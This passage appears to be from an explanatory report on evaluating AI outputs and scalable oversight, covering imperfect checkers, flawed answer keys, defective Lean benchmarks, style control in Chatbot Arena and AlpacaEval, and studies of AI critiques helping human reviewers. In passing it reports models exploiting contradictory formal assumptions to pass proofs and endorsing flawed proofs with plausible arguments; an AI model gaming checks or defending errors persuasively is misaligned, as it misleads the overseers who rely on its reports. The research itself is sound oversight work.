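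An AI system can reduce the work for experts by picking out suspected errors for them to confirm. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 proofs that an AI check had flagged and confirmed errors in 26. The other three were correct, but the AI had compared them with a reference proof that went further than the statement required and had treated the missing part as an error. Reviewing flagged proofs mostly catches false alarms like these. The experts looked at only 18 of the 371 proofs that the AI had classified as taking a different route from the human proof. An evaluator would have to sample more of the proofs an AI check passes to find out how many errors it misses.

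Mistakes in expert labels can hide the very problem the evaluation is looking for. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the share of answers that an imperfect checker marks correct as

r = s × θ + α × (1 − θ),

where θ is the true share of correct answers, s is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and α is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. If s and α are known, the true share is

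θ = (r − α) / (s − α).

Suppose experts label the hard tasks in the two-model example and accept 90% of correct answers. They accept 15% of the old model's wrong answers, but 25% of the new model's because those are more convincing. They would report that correctness rose from 41% to 43%, when it actually fell from 35% to 28%. The formula can correct this only if the evaluator estimates α separately for each model, which requires a sample of answers with more reliable labels.

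Answer keys can be wrong too, and hard questions are especially difficult to write and check. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 668 of them correct as written, repaired another 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Eight leading models averaged 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

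An error in the answer key distorts measured false approval as well as accuracy. A correct answer is counted as wrong, so an evaluator who approves it appears to have been fooled. If hard questions have more faulty keys, the approval gap will seem to grow with difficulty even when evaluators do equally well at every level.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Its kernel, a small program at its core, checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules, so good prose cannot make an invalid proof pass. But the kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement, so somebody has to make sure that statement matches the original problem.

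In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings and, in 398 cases, a mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample to a statement that models were supposed to prove. Some problems appear in several variants, so these counts are not error rates.

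Many defects come from differences between Lean and ordinary mathematics. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a translation that looks right can have a different meaning. Other translations leave out a condition or contain contradictory assumptions. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a model can use contradictory assumptions to "prove" the theorem without doing the intended mathematics. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that such defects can raise or lower a model's score.

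*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a theorem whose formal version seemed faithful when translated back into ordinary language, even though two of its assumptions contradicted each other. The project now replaces each theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it didn't depend on the original conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other.

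A third comparison is between a proof and what people announce about it. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI had announced in August 2026 with machine-checked proofs. They recommend checking how the formal statement relates to the theorem in the manuscript, and how that theorem relates to the advertised achievement. They found no confirmed substantive error in any main result.

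Reviewers reported one apparent error that came from the software used to extract text from a PDF. The software had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failing into the probability of succeeding. The reviewers' objection was plausible for the altered formula, and they withdrew it once they saw the original. Labels can therefore be trusted only if graders see the same output that the model or its developers produced.

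### Testing approval with a regression

A table by difficulty shows whether the approval gap grows, but not whether style explains the growth. A logistic regression can estimate the influence of correctness, style and difficulty together. A simple version is

log-odds of approval = b₀ + b₁C + b₂S + b₃D + b₄(C × D) + b₅(S × D).

C is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. S measures surface quality in standard deviations from the average, and D is 1 for a hard task and 0 for an easy one. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of approval.

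The last two terms are interactions, which let the effects of correctness and style change with difficulty. On hard tasks, correctness affects approval less if b₄ is negative, and style affects it more if b₅ is positive. The table uses invented coefficients: b₀ = −2, b₁ = 4, b₂ = 0.3, b₃ = 0.5, b₄ = −2 and b₅ = 0.7.

| Chance of approval | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, average polish (S = 0) | 12% | 18% |
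| Wrong answer, high polish (S = 2) | 20% | 62% |
| Correct answer, average polish (S = 0) | 88% | 62% |

On hard tasks, this evaluator is as likely to approve a highly polished wrong answer as a correct one with average polish.

To compare two models, the evaluator adds a regression term for which model produced the output and lets it interact with correctness and difficulty. The analysis must also account for repeated tasks and raters, since one lenient rater may give many of the approvals. A mixed-effects regression does this by giving each task or rater its own baseline. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used one in *Human-AI Complementarity* to compare human and AI ratings of the same examples.

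It takes a lot of data to tell whether a new model's effect differs between hard and easy tasks (an interaction). In the two-model example, the new model multiplied the odds of false approval by 3.3 on hard tasks and by 1.7 on easy ones. The effect on hard tasks is 1.9 times the effect on easy ones, but the 95% interval for that ratio is about 0.2 to 17, because the new model got only seven easy tasks wrong. The evaluator would need many more easy tasks to learn whether false approval increased more on hard tasks.

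### Controlling for style

The voting site Chatbot Arena uses a similar regression without correctness labels. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced the method in August 2024. In their model, the probability that model A beats model B is

σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

Each β is a model's strength. The list z describes how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, and γ gives the weight of each difference. For length, the difference is

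(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as almost equal in length, with a difference of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The style-controlled ranking uses only the β values, which estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

Suppose model A leads model B by 100 rating points, so it should win 64% of their contests, and its answers are always twice as long as B's. If the weight for length is 0.6, an invented figure, the extra length adds 0.2 to the log-odds that A wins. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applies style control to a French voting site, converts strengths into ratings by multiplying them by 400/ln 10, or about 174. Length therefore accounts for about 35 points of A's lead, leaving about 65 after style control.

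When Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied the method to real votes, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first on hard prompts. Length had a far larger effect than any other style feature. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the style-controlled ranking has been the site's default since May 2025.

AlpacaEval uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) fitted a regression with terms for which model wrote the answer, the difference in length, and the instruction's difficulty. They then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

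The correction was tested by asking GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed. The table shows the win rate of those answers against the model's standard ones.

| | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |

The correction removed most of the benefit of asking for longer answers. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. That is evidence of better agreement with human voters, but not necessarily with the truth, because Arena did not control for style at the time.

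Correcting scores for answer length can create a new way to cheat. A developer could cut answers short on instructions where the model does badly. The regression used for the correction might then attribute the losses to length and remove them from the score. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large length effects to prevent this.

The main objection to style control is that style and substance often go together. A longer answer may contain a derivation that makes it more useful, or a condition that makes it correct. If voters prefer it for that reason, the regression may attribute the preference to length and remove real quality from the score. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem, and Arena repeats the warning about a later control for positive sentiment. *VisionArena* (2024), which ranks models that answer questions about images, also controlled for how specific a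 response was, although specificity is arguably part of the substance.

Style control therefore estimates only which model people would prefer if certain visible features were equal. It can't show whether the preferred answer is correct. A confident false claim can still win if its appeal doesn't come from one of the measured features. Reporting the rankings with and without style control, along with correctness where it is known, is safer than treating the controlled ranking as a measure of correctness.

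### Changing one thing at a time

An experiment can separate style from substance more reliably than a regression on existing votes. The evaluator starts with a correct answer, plants an error in a copy, and writes a plain and a polished version of each. Each judge sees only one of the four versions, assigned at random.

If people approve the polished error more often than the plain one, the polish caused the difference, provided that the rewriting didn't change the content. Comparing the two polished versions shows how well people can detect the error when the writing is equally good. Repeating the experiment with some answers that are easy to check and others that are hard to check would test the rater model's prediction that polish matters more when checking is difficult.

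The answers being compared must not differ in other ways. Li and colleagues, who tested AI judges with polished and padded errors, explain why restyling answers from an existing collection of human preferences isn't enough. People chose between the original versions, which already differed in style if they came from different models. Rewriting them may change which one is better.

Planting errors is an older method. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, showed deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and language models. McAleese and colleagues developed a harder version for code by paying programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and check that an AI reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

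The planted bugs were harder to find and more serious on average than the bugs that raters had noticed in ordinary ChatGPT answers. Neither set represents all of a model's errors, because people designed the planted bugs to be difficult and the other set includes only bugs that somebody had already caught.

Planted errors can also be too easy. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code that describes computer hardware. Planted bugs made the reviewers look better than they were, because the reviewers missed more of the real ones. Unchecked simulation results made the reviewers appear to have a weakness they did not have. *RTLReviewBench* recommends using real defects where possible and checking the source of the labels.

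The reviewers' more common failure was rejecting correct designs. A test that contains only flawed outputs can't detect this, since a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Evaluators should include correct outputs from the same tasks and report both false rejections and false approvals.

### Do AI critiques help people find errors?

Current AI assistance tends to make people agree with the AI, which helps when the AI is right and does harm when it is wrong. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions and deception-detection tasks. Some people worked alone. Others saw three possible answers with short explanations, or worked through smaller questions, often with the AI's answer already filled in. The researchers took the most common answer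 among three people.

| Kind of help | Human accuracy on all items | Human accuracy on items the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller questions | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. On items the AI got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the first kind of help and 11.5 with the second. Reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden both effects.

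People also made poor use of the alternatives. On one test of deception, when the AI's first choice was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 11% of those who picked a listed answer chose the right one. They didn't know how the AI had ranked the answers, so they weren't simply deferring to its first choice. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons between groups don't establish cause and effect. The two kinds of help also used different AI models, so the results can't show which method is better.

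Suggested answers differ from critiques, and the form of help matters. Jain and colleagues had people check factual claims on which an AI checker had low confidence. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was correct. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, not a significant difference. When the verdict was wrong, people who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were less accurate than unaided raters.

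As raters gained experience, their unaided accuracy on the full set of claims rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall. An evaluator who tests an assistant only on beginners may therefore overestimate its value to experienced raters.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit on questions where the AI was least confident. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points when the AI's suggestions were correct and 5.3 points, which was not significant, when they were wrong.

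Earlier studies were more encouraging. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching, in which a model knows more than the participants but less than experts. Participants work with the model, and their results are then judged by experts or checked against an answer key. People who could question a chatbot scored about 10 points higher than the chatbot and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial was small, with four participants on each of two tasks.

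McAleese and colleagues tested critiques written by a version of GPT-4 trained to find faults in code. The AI critic found more planted bugs than paid programmers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Programmers who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, and reported fewer false ones. This is good evidence that critiques can help with code, though both the critic and the code it reviewed came from models that are now old.

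AI reviewers differ in how often they invent problems. *PRISM* (2026) compared AI reviewers of scientific papers and found that some caught more critical flaws than human reviewers. About 3.6% of the flaws reported by one system did not exist, compared with 16.2% for another, and all the invented flaws were minor. Such a tool can point an expert to more possible flaws, but somebody still has to confirm them.

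On research-level work in *ProofCouncil* (2026), an AI critic accepted an incorrect proof that human referees later rejected, and rejected another that they considered correct apart from minor revisions. On a third problem, a critic that had followed the work accepted seven versions of an incomplete solution. A fresh critic rejected all seven, so it seems to help if the critic hasn't seen earlier drafts.

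An AI critic can be much more useful when a person already suspects an error. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) reports that models first endorsed flawed proofs in published economics and defended them with plausible arguments. A person had to point to a possible flaw before AI made it easier to check, by following the reasoning and doing the algebra.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for reviewing the work of AI agents. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Evaluators of such tools should therefore measure accuracy as well as speed and confidence.

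Shi and colleagues suggest that AI assistance should produce evidence, tests or smaller questions that people can verify, rather than a verdict they have to trust. Adding more AI reviewers is no substitute for that verification. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, all agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw that did not exist. The paper calls this error its most instructive failure and credits a single empirical test with ending it, rather than better arguments between agents.
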